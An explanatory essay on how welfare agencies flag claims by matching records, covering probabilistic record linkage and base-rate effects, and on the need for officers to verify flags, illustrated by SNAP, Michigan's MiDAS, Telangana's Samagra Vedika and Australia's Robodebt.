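# Anomaly flags in welfare records and the officer's duty to verify them

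## What a flag is and how it can stop a benefit

Welfare agencies pay benefits to people who meet conditions of income, residence, age or family size, and do much of the checking by comparing records. Software compares the claimant's application with records in other databases, such as employers' wage reports, death registrations, prison rolls and other agencies' benefit files. When something in the records needs attention, the software puts a mark, called a flag, on the claim. Flags help agencies find overpayments and fraud, but agencies have also relied on them to stop benefits or claim money back when the claimant was entitled to the payment.

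The practice is widespread but not universal. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (2026) wrote, in response to an official information request, that it uses no AI models or automated systems to detect benefit fraud. In the United States the practice is growing, and much of the current evidence comes from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which many Americans still call food stamps. States run SNAP under US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rules. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) puts the number of recipients at roughly 36 million.

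### One claim, from application to stopped payment

Denise Harper is an invented claimant in an invented American state. She has two children and works part-time in a bakery. In May she applies for SNAP, declares her bakery wages and begins to receive $410 a month. She also worked in a warehouse until mid-April, but she does not list that job because she left it before she applied.

In August the state checks its SNAP recipients against the wages that employers have reported for April to June. This is data matching, the computerised comparison of records held in different databases. The software first has to work out which wage records are Denise's, using her Social Security number and perhaps her name and date of birth. Deciding which records in different databases belong to the same person is called record linkage, or entity resolution, and it can introduce errors of its own. In this case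 the software links the records correctly, but it raises a flag because the wage file shows two employers and the claim shows one.

Both records are true. The warehouse paid Denise in April, and she had no job there in May. A quarterly wage total doesn't show when she worked her last shift.

The flag should then go to an officer, the public employee who decides what happens to a flagged claim. Some systems have skipped this step. Michigan's MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment insurance fraud, accused more than 40,000 people over two years with no human involvement and demanded repayment with penalties of 400 percent, according to Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*. The state later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud determinations, and 93 percent of them involved no fraud, Blake reports. Maryland, by contrast, kept paying a SNAP recipient after a match identified the person as having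 a $2 million lottery win in July 2023. The state was still paying in February 2026, by which time the winner had received another $9,000, according to CBS News' *Maryland wrongly paid SNAP benefits to $2M lottery winner* (2026).

Suppose an officer does open Denise's case. The easiest time to settle the matter is now, with an upfront check, which is a check made after the flag and before anyone contacts the claimant or stops the payment. British officials skipped this check when they suspended Child Benefit on the basis of travel records. For Denise, a phone call to the warehouse would be enough. The call would also count as independent verification, which means confirming the fact behind a flag from a source other than the match or model that produced it. US federal law requires independent verification in many matching programmes. Rereading the same wage file would not count, because it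 would only repeat what the first reading showed.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output when other evidence should lead to a different answer. It can lead an officer to accept a mistaken flag when the screen shows "unreported employment" at the top of the case and the payslips that suggest otherwise are several clicks down.

This officer makes no call. The agency writes to Denise, gives her ten days to explain the warehouse wages, and suspends her September payment. The suspension is an adverse action, a term that covers any refusal, suspension, reduction or termination of a benefit, and any demand for repayment or penalty.

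If Denise sends in her final payslip, the officer restores the payment, and the flag was a false positive, meaning a flag on a correct claim. But she may not reply, because she has moved or finds the letter hard to follow. Agencies close cases solely because a claimant did not reply. New York City has a closing code for failure to provide information during the period of an award, separate from its code for duplicate assistance. An agency using such a code counts Denise in its statistics as a claimant who did not cooperate. It does not count a false positive, because it never learned when she left the warehouse.

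### Inconsistency flags, duplicate flags and risk scores

Denise's flag was an inconsistency flag, which software raises when two records about a claimant disagree, for example on income or residence. Records can disagree more starkly than hers did. USDA (2026) compared the recipient lists of 29 state agencies with federal databases and flagged 185,986 people who were receiving SNAP but were listed as dead in Social Security records.

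A duplicate flag is raised when two records appear to show the same person claiming twice. The department raised 247,575 of these within single states and 108,670 across state lines, in each case because one Social Security number appeared more than once. If Denise had moved from a neighbouring state in the spring and that state had been slow to close her old case, she could have been flagged too. An Illinois official told Agri-Pulse that the federal system for finding people on the rolls of several states runs quarterly and can take a month to respond, so the information may be out of date when it arrives. A newer clearinghouse answers instantly, but only for the states that have joined it, and not all states will have joined before 2027.

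A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a claim is to be wrong, based on its resemblance to past claims. It doesn't require any disagreement between records. Blake reports that Nevada has spent about $1 million on a system that scores potential errors this way, and that its workers start with the highest-scoring cases. Some products mix the methods. Michigan's MiCARA, for example, combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies before the state approves a case.

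| Output | What the software has to go on | A possible innocent explanation | What the officer has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency flag | Two records that disagree about one claimant | The job ended before the claim began | Which record is right for the months of the claim |
| Duplicate flag | Two records that seem to describe one person | A recent move, or a mistyped number | Whether this is one person, and whether both agencies paid for the same month |
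| Risk score | Likeness to earlier claims that were wrong | The claim is unusual and correct | Nothing specific; the officer has to look for an error and may find none |

The last row is the difficult one for a claimant. Denise can answer a question about a warehouse, but a score of 0.82 does not identify any fact that she could prove or disprove.

### Why a wrong payment is not yet fraud

If the flag had been right and Denise still worked at the warehouse in May, the state would have overpaid her, but it would not yet know whether the cause was error or fraud. Fraud is a deliberate false statement or concealment. Error is a wrong payment without that intent, and either the claimant or the agency can cause it. Denise made an error if she thought a few temporary shifts did not count, but committed fraud if she knew they counted and hid them. The mismatch in the records would look the same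 in both cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) explains that double enrolment can also be an error or a fraud, depending on the circumstances. In SNAP, the state has to establish intent in an administrative or criminal process before it can impose a penalty, according to APHSA, the association of American state and local human services agencies.

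People lose this distinction most often over a single statistic. USDA (2026) put the SNAP payment error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. To produce the figure, each state reviews a sample of about 1,000 cases a year. Reviewers reconstruct what each household should have received in one month and compare it with what the household got. They disregard small discrepancies, at present those up to $58, as APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026) describes. The rate is then

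(overpayments + underpayments) ÷ all benefits paid.

The error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together instead of subtracting one from the other. If ten households receive $200 each, and one of them got $150 too much while another got $60 too little, the errors total $210 out of $2,000. That is a rate of 10.5%, close to the national figure, and it would be the same whether or not anybody had lied. In fiscal 2024, the national rate was 10.93%, with overpayments accounting for 9.26 points and underpayments for 1.67, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *SNAP*.

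USDA (2025) described the payment error rate as "not a measure of program fraud". When it released an earlier year's rates, it attributed payment errors largely to unintentional mistakes by agencies and households. A household may not realise it has to report a temporary rise in income. An officer may also decide a case correctly on the available evidence, only for a reviewer to mark it wrong months later using documents nobody had at the time. The Trump administration has nonetheless presented the errors as fraud, waste and abuse, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026).

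Debt claims give a rough idea of how much overpayment comes from fraud and how much from error. According to the Congressional Research Service, states set out to collect over $352 million for recipients' errors, $85 million for agencies' errors and $54 million for recipient fraud in fiscal 2021. Fraud, which includes selling benefits for cash, made up about 11% of the total. That share excludes undetected fraud, and the errors probably include some cases in which a state suspected intent but could not prove it. A household usually has to repay an overpayment even when the mistake was entirely the agency's, so it can still face an adverse action after a finding of no fraud.

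An anomaly can be described as potential fraud before anyone has established that it is an error. The US Department of Agriculture's inspector general (USDA OIG, 2026) analysed more than 917,000 Ohio households and found over 17,000 with anomalies that "may or may not represent actual errors". State officials attributed some of them to staff typing mistakes, system faults and the data file they had sent. The announcement of the same findings was titled *USDA Office of Inspector General Identifies $13 Million in Potential SNAP Fraud*.

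The first estimate had been $59.7 million, according to a POLITICO report in the Global Food Institute's *Stacy Dean Weighs In on Public Trust Amid SNAP Scrutiny* (2026). Ohio then reviewed the flags. One was on a person over 110 years old, and the state attached a Social Security document showing that the person was alive. Others were on children who received SNAP with no adult recipient on the case, which federal rules allow when the parent is ineligible. The inspector general lowered the estimate to $13.3 million, which Ohio also disputes. Ohio is not a neutral judge of its own payments, and the inspector general calls such revisions routine. Still, the estimate fell by more than three-quarters once somebody compared the flags with the facts.

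Precision is the share of flagged claims that prove to be wrong after someone checks the facts. The base rate is the share of all claims that are wrong, flagged or not. The payment error rate is a poor substitute for the base rate because it measures dollars rather than claims. In the ten-household example, the payment error rate was 10.5% and the base rate was 20%. Precision figures are often missing. For its 29-agency comparison, USDA multiplied the number of flagged records by $2,256, a year of benefits at $188 a month, which comes to about $2.3 billion across the six kinds of flag in its table. That would be the amount at stake if every flag were right and every flagged person were entitled to nothing. The department calls the fraud "potential" and has asked states to check samples of the flags.

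### Why agencies use flags

Flags are still useful. An agency with hundreds of thousands of cases cannot have an officer reread each one every month, and flags help it choose which ones to check. Michigan brought in AI to review more SNAP cases, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The system carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, Blake reports. That is less than $9 in potential errors per review, and the state has not disclosed how often the flags are wrong, so it is hard to judge how well they pick out cases with errors.

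Claimants' lives also change between reviews, and people forget to report a new job or do not know that they must. According to WMAR's *Audit*, Maryland's auditors found four recipients who earned between $4,524 and $13,764 a month but had no wages recorded in the agency's system. Only a comparison with outside records was likely to reveal that. The same auditors found that the agency had overstated one applicant's monthly wages by $1.3 million, so when records do not match, the agency's own may be the wrong one.

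Organised fraud is real and large. Gilman, a sharp critic of fraud-detection software, cites an estimate of $100 billion to $135 billion in stolen unemployment benefits during the pandemic, much of it taken by criminal groups that used stolen identities and bots to file claims in several states. In the autumn of 2026 federal prosecutors took action against more than 40 people over nearly $45 million in intended losses, most of it alleged SNAP fraud, according to Boston 25 News' *Rapper, influencer Shawty Dred indicted in SNAP investigation*. These schemes have little in common with Denise's case. Flags on repeated or implausible Social Security numbers might catch some of them, but a wage match mostly catches people with jobs.

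American states have recently gained a financial motive too. From fiscal 2028, a state with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of its SNAP benefits, which the federal government has always paid in full. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) counts 35 states that may face a bill in the first year. Overpaying Denise raises the error rate, but wrongly cutting her off does not, because the government measures mistaken denials separately and doesn't charge states a share of benefits for them.

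### What the officer has to find out

The facts an officer must establish beyond the flag itself depend on the action the officer plans to take. To reduce or stop a payment, the officer needs to know that the fact behind the flag is true of this claimant in the months in question. A demand for repayment also requires the amount for each month. An accusation of fraud requires evidence of what the claimant knew and intended, which a comparison of wage files can't show. In Denise's case, one date from the warehouse's payroll office would have settled whether the fact behind the flag was true of her in those months, and the officer could have stopped there.

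## How software decides that two records belong to one person

A call to the warehouse could settle Denise's case because the wage record really was hers, and her Social Security number linked it to her claim. Many registers don't share such a number, or they record it with mistakes, so software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses. Different people can have the same details, and one person's details can change or be misspelled. If the software links the wrong records, the officer ends up asking a claimant about, for example, a car that belongs to someone else.

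The most widely used method was published in 1969 by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, according to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020). *Research Note* (2023) mentions that national statistical agencies use versions of it. The method can link two files or find people who appear more than once in a single file, so inconsistency flags and duplicate flags can both depend on it.

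### From two files to a list of pairs

A program first cleans the data by putting names and dates into one format and trying to reduce each person to one row. When USDA assembled its files from 29 state agencies, some states had supplied several rows for one recipient because the person's address had changed, and analysts had to pick out the current one. Ohio's caseworkers had sometimes created a second record for a person by accident, then altered the name to tell the two apart. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Ohio's Use of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2026) points out that numbers or punctuation in a name can then interfere with a comparison with death records.

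Next the program chooses which pairs of records to compare. A million claimants and a million vehicle owners make a trillion possible pairs, almost none of which match. Statisticians cut the number by "blocking", which means the program compares only records that already agree on something simple, such as the first letter of the surname. *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers* (2020) says that blocking makes linkage faster and more accurate. But if a clerk mistyped that first letter in one record, the program never compares it with the same person's other record.

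The program compares each remaining pair of records field by field and notes whether each field agrees. It may also count similar values, such as "Mohd" and "Mohammed", as partial agreement. The result is a pattern, such as "name agrees, district agrees, birth date missing".

### Turning agreement into a weight

Fellegi and Sunter's method gives every field two probabilities:

- **m** is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move and clerks make typing errors.
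- **u** is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. It is high for sex, low for a full birth date, and higher for a common name than for a rare one.

Let m be the probability that a field agrees when two records belong to one person, and u the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people. A field that agrees has a weight of log₂(m/u), and a field that disagrees has a weight of log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. The program adds the weights. Because the logarithms are base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong to one person.

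In a hypothetical register of vehicle owners, the true owner's record agrees with the claimant's on name with probability 0.95 and on district with probability 0.9. An unrelated record agrees on name with probability 0.001 and on district with probability 0.02.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| District | 0.90 | 0.02 | +5.5 | −3.3 |

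A record that agrees on both scores 15.4. That pattern is about 43,000 times as likely for the right person as for a stranger.

The program has to estimate m and u. According to *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024), it commonly does this with a procedure called expectation-maximisation. It starts with rough guesses, uses them to judge which pairs are probably matches, recalculates m and u from those judgements, and repeats until the values barely change.

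Adding the weights also assumes that, once we know whether two records match, agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more or less likely. But names cluster by neighbourhood. If 10% of strangers who share the claimant's name live in the claimant's district, instead of 2%, the total of 15.4 is too high by 2.3 points, and the program will find five times as many wrong matches as expected.

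Last, the program applies two thresholds. It links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends those in between to clerical review, where a person looks at them. This middle band is for pairs whose records contain too little evidence to support either answer. An agency first decides how often it will tolerate linking strangers and how often it will tolerate missing a true match. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that Fellegi and Sunter proved their rule sends the fewest possible pairs to review for those two error rates. An agency can remove the band by merging the thresholds, but then it has to accept more errors of at least one kind.

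According to *Analysis of Linked Files*, the choice of thresholds is subjective and often rests on staff reviewing sample pairs. Clerical review is also limited, because a clerk who sees only the same two records as the software can correct a careless link but cannot learn from them whether a claimant owns a car.

### Twenty strangers in a register of a million

A weight of 15.4 is nearly decisive in a small register, but not in a large one. An unrelated person agrees on both name and district with probability 0.001 × 0.02, or 0.00002, so a register of a million vehicle owners would contain about 20 strangers who match by chance.

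The claimant's own record, if there is one, matches with probability 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. So even if the agency knows that the claimant is somewhere in the register, the chance that a given match is the right one is

0.855 ÷ (0.855 + 20) ≈ 4%.

The same calculation can be done with weights. The odds that a record picked at random from the register is the claimant's are one in a million, or −19.9 on the base-2 scale. Adding the evidence's weight of 15.4 gives −4.5, or odds of about 1 to 23. In a register of this size, the weight has to pass 20 before a link is more likely right than wrong. In a register of 10,000 owners, a link based on the same evidence would be right about 81% of the time. An agency that tunes its thresholds on a small pilot file and then applies them to a whole state can therefore get far worse results from the same code.

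Most people who claim food aid are not in a register of car owners at all. If one claimant in twenty is, the 4% falls to about 0.2%. (Base rates do similar damage to risk scores.)

A full date of birth would remove most of these chance matches. If birthdays are spread evenly over 55 years, a stranger shares a claimant's date of birth about once in 20,000 times, so the expected number of chance matches falls from 20 to 0.001. The date is much less useful where clerks entered 1 January for people who did not know their birthday. If a tenth of the register has that birthday, a claimant who also has it still matches two strangers on average.

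How the software presents its result can also mislead the officer. The original model evaluates each pair of records separately, so it can link several records to one person. Later versions choose only the best match for each record, which is sensible when everyone in one file also appears in the other. But when a claimant has no car, the best match is still a stranger, and an officer who sees one car owner on the screen cannot tell that about 20 people fit equally well.

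### Syed Ali and Syed Hyder Ali

In the Indian state of Telangana, a food security card entitles poor households to subsidised grain. A family cannot hold one if it owns a car, if its income passes a limit, or if a member has a regular job or owns a shop. Since 2016 the state has checked such conditions with Samagra Vedika, a system that links residents' records across as many as 30 government databases. Posidex Technologies originally built it for the Hyderabad police to profile people of interest. By 2018 most of the state's welfare schemes used it, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), which presents an Al Jazeera investigation.

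When Samagra Vedika finds a close enough match with a record that shows a family breaking one of the conditions, it tags the family as ineligible. The state describes the method as machine learning and entity resolution. It refused to release the source code or the data formats, saying the company had rights over them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system uses anything like Fellegi and Sunter's weights, what its threshold is, or whether doubtful pairs ever go to clerical review.

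Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow, peels garlic for a living and shares a three-room house in Hyderabad with 12 relatives. Samagra Vedika wrongly matched her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. Both men's names contain "Syed" and "Ali", which are common in Hyderabad.

The authorities had cancelled the family's card in 2016. They did not act on Bee's renewal application for four years, then rejected it in 2021 because of the car. By her account nobody came to the house, though a visit would very likely have shown that there was no car. With help from ASEEM, a local non-profit, she obtained the car's registration number and traced its real owner. Officials then agreed that the system had made an error, but they rejected her again, saying that the family earned too much. The investigation found that this was also wrong. In January 2024 she was still waiting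 for a card.

The rules still required physical verification, and an officer had to look at the system's answer before deciding. Officers could overrule the system if they gave reasons and evidence, but they did not have to justify accepting its answer, even when the link was wrong. This can only strengthen automation bias. Bee, the claimant, had a still harder task, since she could not show that the car belonged to someone else until she knew which car it was.

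In another case, Maher Bee's family applied for a card in 2018, and officials rejected them in 2021 on the mistaken grounds that they owned a four-wheeler. Polio had paralysed her husband's left leg, and he could not drive. The reporters visited three of about ten families in a court petition and confirmed that the system had tagged all three wrongly.

From 2014 to 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. Samagra Vedika cannot account for all of these, because it entered the food programme only in 2016, as a pilot. The Caravan reports that the state's affidavit described most of the cancelled cards as "bogus" or "duplicate". Officials had found them by adding Aadhaar numbers, India's biometric identity numbers, to the ration database and looking for repeats. In 2019, one Hyderabad family learned that something was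 wrong when the machine at their ration shop recognised none of their fingerprints.

### The Supreme Court's order and the 7.5% figure

The activist S. Q. Masood challenged the cancellations in the Telangana High Court, which dismissed the case because the pandemic lockdown had ended. Masood appealed. In April 2022, two judges of the Supreme Court of India, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), directed the state to verify in the field all the cards it had cancelled under central government directives of 2016. They also ordered the state to consider cardholders' complaints without undue delay, and its most senior civil servant to explain on affidavit what field checks, if any, the state had made before cancelling the cards.

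At the hearing, Masood's lawyer argued that the state had relied on a computer algorithm and had given people no chance to be heard, according to Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*. The judges had learned that the state considered 17 parameters. They did not find the software unlawful, and their written order does not mention it.

The state received 491,899 applications for verification. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. These figures don't establish a minimum or maximum for the share of cards wrongly rejected, though the Pulitzer Center's account treats 7.5% as a minimum.

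The processed applications amount to only about 11% of the roughly 1.9 million cancelled cards, and they are not a random sample, because people had to apply. Someone who really did hold two cards had little reason to apply, which would make the error rate higher among applicants than among all cancellations. But a family that had moved away, or had never understood why the card stopped working, might not have applied either, which would have the opposite effect.

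Approval is also an imperfect test of whether the original cancellation was wrong. A family that was too well off in 2016 could have become poor by 2022. Officials could also reject a family whose card they should never have cancelled, as they did with Bismillah Bee when they dropped the claim about a car and cited an income she did not have. Because the cancellations mixed Aadhaar duplicates with Samagra Vedika's tags, the 7.5% is not an error rate for either. Still, officials themselves found 15,471 households entitled to food after the state had cancelled their cards or turned them down.

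Telangana's defence deserves consideration because the old system had serious faults. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, told Al Jazeera that in-person verification had depended on officials' discretion, which was opaque and open to misuse and had led to corruption. India's food programmes have a long history of officials diverting subsidies and people claiming under false identities. An officer who can approve anyone can also sell approvals, and a rule that makes officers explain their departures from a database is one way to stop that. The rule would have been fairer if it had also required officers to confirm car ownership before refusing someone rice.

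The accuracy claims are weaker. The government said that it attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of all cases and had corrected most of those errors. That figure depends on what counts as a case. If the system checks 1,000 families and tags 100 as owners, 50 of them wrongly, it has made an error in 5% of the families checked, but half of its ownership tags are wrong. Ranjan later said that the system filtered spurious applications with 95% efficiency, up from 84%, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). If that means the share of ineligible applicants it catches, it doesn't show how many eligible applicants it also flags. Ranjan also said that field checks by several departments had found very high accuracy, but neither the state nor Posidex has published the data needed to test this.

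No better figure has emerged since. In November 2023 the High Court found that two of the women who had gone to court were eligible, but they had to wait until the state issued new cards, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. In January 2024 the state invited applications for new cards and screened the applications with Samagra Vedika. Hyderabad News Hunt's *No other state has done this* reports that a large distribution followed in July 2025, when ministers announced more than 561,000 new cards, but that total does not show how many went to families who had wrongly lost an old one.

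In July 2026 ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, were still asking Telangana to carry out the Supreme Court's directions on field verification, according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop 'illegal' unified card plan* (2026). They also objected to a planned "unified card" that would combine each resident's welfare records and eliminate what the state called the "human interface". One proposed use is to send death certificates automatically to the pensions database, so the state can remove the pensioner's name.

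Related schemes show why a software match needs checking. The Reporters' Collective found that a family database in the northern state of Haryana had wrongly listed thousands of people as dead, and they lost their pensions. In December 2024, India's central government told parliament that it had advised all states to verify each suspect ration card properly, including in the field, before deleting it (Department of Food and Public Distribution, *Cancellation of Ration Cards Due to e-KYC*, 2024). This advice leaves the decision with the states.

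### Dead and duplicate recipients in American records

American death and duplicate matches mostly start from a Social Security number, which two people rarely share by chance. But one of the files may be wrong. If a caseworker mistypes a digit and enters a dead person's number, the software will find an exact match for a recipient who is alive. In its 29-agency comparison, USDA also found 441,572 recipients with placeholder numbers such as 999-99-9999. Unless analysts remove these entries first, everyone with the same placeholder looks like one person enrolled many times.

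Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins has described the matches as established facts. In November 2025 Rollins said that close to 186,000 dead people were "receiving a check", according to Agri-Pulse's *States respond to claims of fraud in SNAP*. By June 2026 the figure given in an interview had risen to 300,000 dead people, with over half a million others getting benefits twice. Rollins's own social media post that month, reproduced in Townhall's *USDA Uncovers Hundreds of Thousands of SNAP Fraud Cases* (2026), gave 186,000 and more than 400,000. USDA's published count of death flags matches the 186,000 figure, but its two kinds of duplicate flag total only 356,245.

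The figure of 300,000 also appears in a USDA official's declaration in a lawsuit over state data, but there it refers to "potential instances" of dead people on the rolls. A California official replied that even if all of them were correct, they would make up 1.6% of participants in the states concerned.

State officials gave several reasons why a dead person might appear on a benefit file without fraud. The agency needs time to learn of a death and confirm it, so any large sample of cases will include some people who have died. The state may have issued the benefit while the person was alive, leaving money on the card afterwards. The death record can also be wrong. The Western Journal's *Why It Took the Feds so Long to Stop Sending Benefits* quotes a 2013 finding by the US Government Accountability Office that the Social Security Administration did not independently verify every death report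 before adding it to its records. Federal rules therefore require a state that finds a death match to compare other identifying details, notify the household and let it respond before cutting or ending the benefit.

Ignoring matches is also risky. Maryland's auditors counted 1,858 instances of people receiving food or cash aid while in prison between June 2021 and February 2025, according to CBS News. The state compared its rolls with prison records every week, but the prison data was incomplete, so the software missed some people. Staff also did not always act on the matches it found.

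USDA's May 2026 report gives counts of flags but no results from the samples it asked states to check case by case. The best evidence of what such checks find comes from separate work by USDA's inspector general on individual states. In Georgia, the first estimate of potential fraud was about $280 million, but it fell by something like 95% after the state reviewed it, a former USDA employee told POLITICO in a report republished by the Global Food Institute. This figure comes from one anonymous person's memory of a review that was still unfinished in July 2026. Georgia had objected, for example, that an out-of-state address could belong to someone who had moved away and whose case the state had already closed.

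Ohio's review is further along, and its details are public. The inspector general examined 15.2 million records for fiscal 2024, with one record for each person in each month. Only 536, or about 0.004%, matched a death record. In USDA's 29-agency comparison, the median state had 0.6% of its records flagged as deceased, a rate some 170 times as high. Ohio may have had unusually few dead recipients, but so wide a gap suggests that the inspector general and USDA counted different things. Because one person could have up to 12 records, the 536 records could represent as few as 45 people. The benefits at issue totaled $154,294, a little over 1% of the $13.3 million the inspector general questioned.

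Duplicate Social Security numbers accounted for another 1,846 records and $213,814. Often the same number appeared in two counties in one month, which looks like a person collecting twice. Ohio said that its system creates a second record when someone's details change during the month, and that other controls prevent a double payment. The USDA Office of Inspector General could not confirm this from the file it had, and left Ohio to review the cases and determine whether it had paid anyone twice.

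## How averaged incomes turned record mismatches into debts

Two accurate records about the same person can disagree because they cover different periods, as Denise's did. An officer who spread the warehouse's total reported wages for the quarter evenly from April to June would credit her with warehouse wages in May and June, when she had none. Agencies in Australia and Michigan did this on a large scale. Australia used the results to demand repayment, and Michigan also used them to accuse people of fraud.

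### An accurate total in the wrong fortnight

Australian benefits such as Newstart, for unemployed people, and Austudy, for students, depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Claimants declare that income every two weeks. The Australian Taxation Office holds a total for the whole year, reported by employers.

Suppose that someone has no work for 13 fortnights and claims benefit, then takes a job at $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 and stops claiming. The claimant correctly declares zero 13 times. The employer correctly reports $26,000. Income averaging divides the annual total evenly:

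$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = $1,000 a fortnight.

The claimant now appears to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight on benefit and declared none of it. If the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200, an income of $1,000 would reduce it by $400. Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to $5,200, although the claimant was not overpaid at all.

When a claimant leaves benefit for a job partway through the year, averaging their annual income gives the wrong figure for every fortnight, even though the annual total is correct. Some of the wages from the new job are counted in the months before it began, when the claimant was still on benefit. The higher those wages are, the larger the false debt, until the calculated benefit entitlement falls to zero.

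For someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, averaging gives the right answer. It would also do no harm in this example if the employer reported the exact dates of the job and the agency spread the wages over only those dates. But the dates on file were not always accurate, and even accurate dates don't help when someone works changing hours for one employer all year, as students often do. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the public inquiry into the Australian scheme, pointed out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

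### What Australian officers checked before Robodebt

Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, has compared claimants' declarations with tax records since 2001. For years, when the two differed, an officer first asked the claimant about it. If the claimant did not reply or could not find the documents, Centrelink asked the employer or bank what the person had earned in each fortnight, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020). It raised a debt only if the fortnightly figures showed an overpayment. Officers dealt with about 20,000 of these cases a year.

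In 2015 the government approved a much larger programme, which Australians came to call Robodebt. It initially covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. The government expected the budget package that contained it to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. (Australian amounts are in Australian dollars.)

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the programme in July 2023. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the commission's account of what changed. Officers had previously examined the file, spoken to the claimant and used their legal powers to question employers. Under Robodebt, the tax office figure became the main evidence of income, and the department could raise a debt from it without confirmation from the employer or the claimant. Claimants received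 an income figure and a period, which might not be the period they had worked, and had to show that the figure was wrong. Officers had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the claimant's agreement that it reflected their real income. Under Robodebt, it applied automatically whenever the claimant did not supply acceptable information. The department planned to run most cases entirely online, with as little human involvement as possible.

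The commission pointed out that a discrepancy need not be an overpayment, though the savings estimate seems to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant hundreds of thousands of debts. It also thought that the 20,000 or so files officers had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the overpayments. If so, the remaining flags were much less likely to indicate real overpayments, and the department was about to check them less carefully.

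The department had warnings. Its pilot suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate, because they would rely on averages. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had stressed that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The version of the plan that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that income assessment would not change. A Federal Court judge, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, quotes the commission's finding that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the legal position had reversed.

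### A debt of $3,215.38 that should have been $1.48

Deanna Amato worked for a café throughout the 2011–12 financial year. She worked full-time until February, then began studying and switched to casual work. From April to June she received $2,882.20 in Austudy. The department reviewed those payments more than five years later, under a version of Robodebt that began in February 2017. *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (Brumby-Rendell, 2019) sets out the process as part of Amato's legal case, based largely on facts the government had agreed to.

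The department first compared a claimant's declared income with the tax office total. If someone had received benefits for only part of a year, it used the same proportion of the annual total, so the inconsistency flag itself depended on averaging. The claimant in the earlier example, who received benefits for half the year, would get a letter about an apparent gap of $13,000. People had 28 days to respond.

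If they didn't, an officer took over the case. The software divided the tax office total by the number of days in the recorded period of employment, then multiplied by 14 to give a fortnightly income. If this produced a debt of more than $50, the officer searched the file for an explanation, such as payslips that the department had already verified. Under the instructions, the officer could rely on the average, but not on the income the claimant had declared at the time unless the department had verified it. The officer then tried twice to telephone the claimant, and if that failed, the average became the claimant's official income.

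The department wrote to an address that Amato had left about three years earlier. In October 2017 the post office returned one letter, but the department kept writing there. In February 2018 two calls went unanswered, and an officer recorded: "Because customer failed to answer both attempts, match data will be applied". Victoria Legal Aid, which represented Amato, said the averaged figure for the relevant fortnights was almost four times what she had earned.

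The department demanded $2,924.28 and added a penalty of $291.10. The debt alone was larger than all the Austudy she had received in those months, because the calculation included a fortnight for which she had received none. In September 2018 the government took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87, and she found out the following January.

When Amato complained, an officer did a "quality compliance check" and removed the extra fortnight. The officer kept the averages, so the debt still stood at $2,754.82, including the penalty. Only after she sued did the department use its powers to get records from her employer and bank. These showed an overpayment of $1.48, which the department waived, and a net underpayment of $485.16. In its letter to her, the department mentioned only the $1.48.

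In 2018 Centrelink told Madeleine Masterton, another Victoria Legal Aid client, that she owed $3,725.04, before a penalty. It reduced the debt to $602.87 within a week of her filing a court case. It then accepted the income she had originally declared, which left no debt. The government argued that the court no longer had a dispute to decide.

### Why an average could not prove a debt

Under Australia's Social Security Act, a benefit payment becomes a debt only if the person was not entitled to it. For Austudy, entitlement depended on income in the fortnight of the payment, so officials needed evidence about that fortnight before they could demand the money back.

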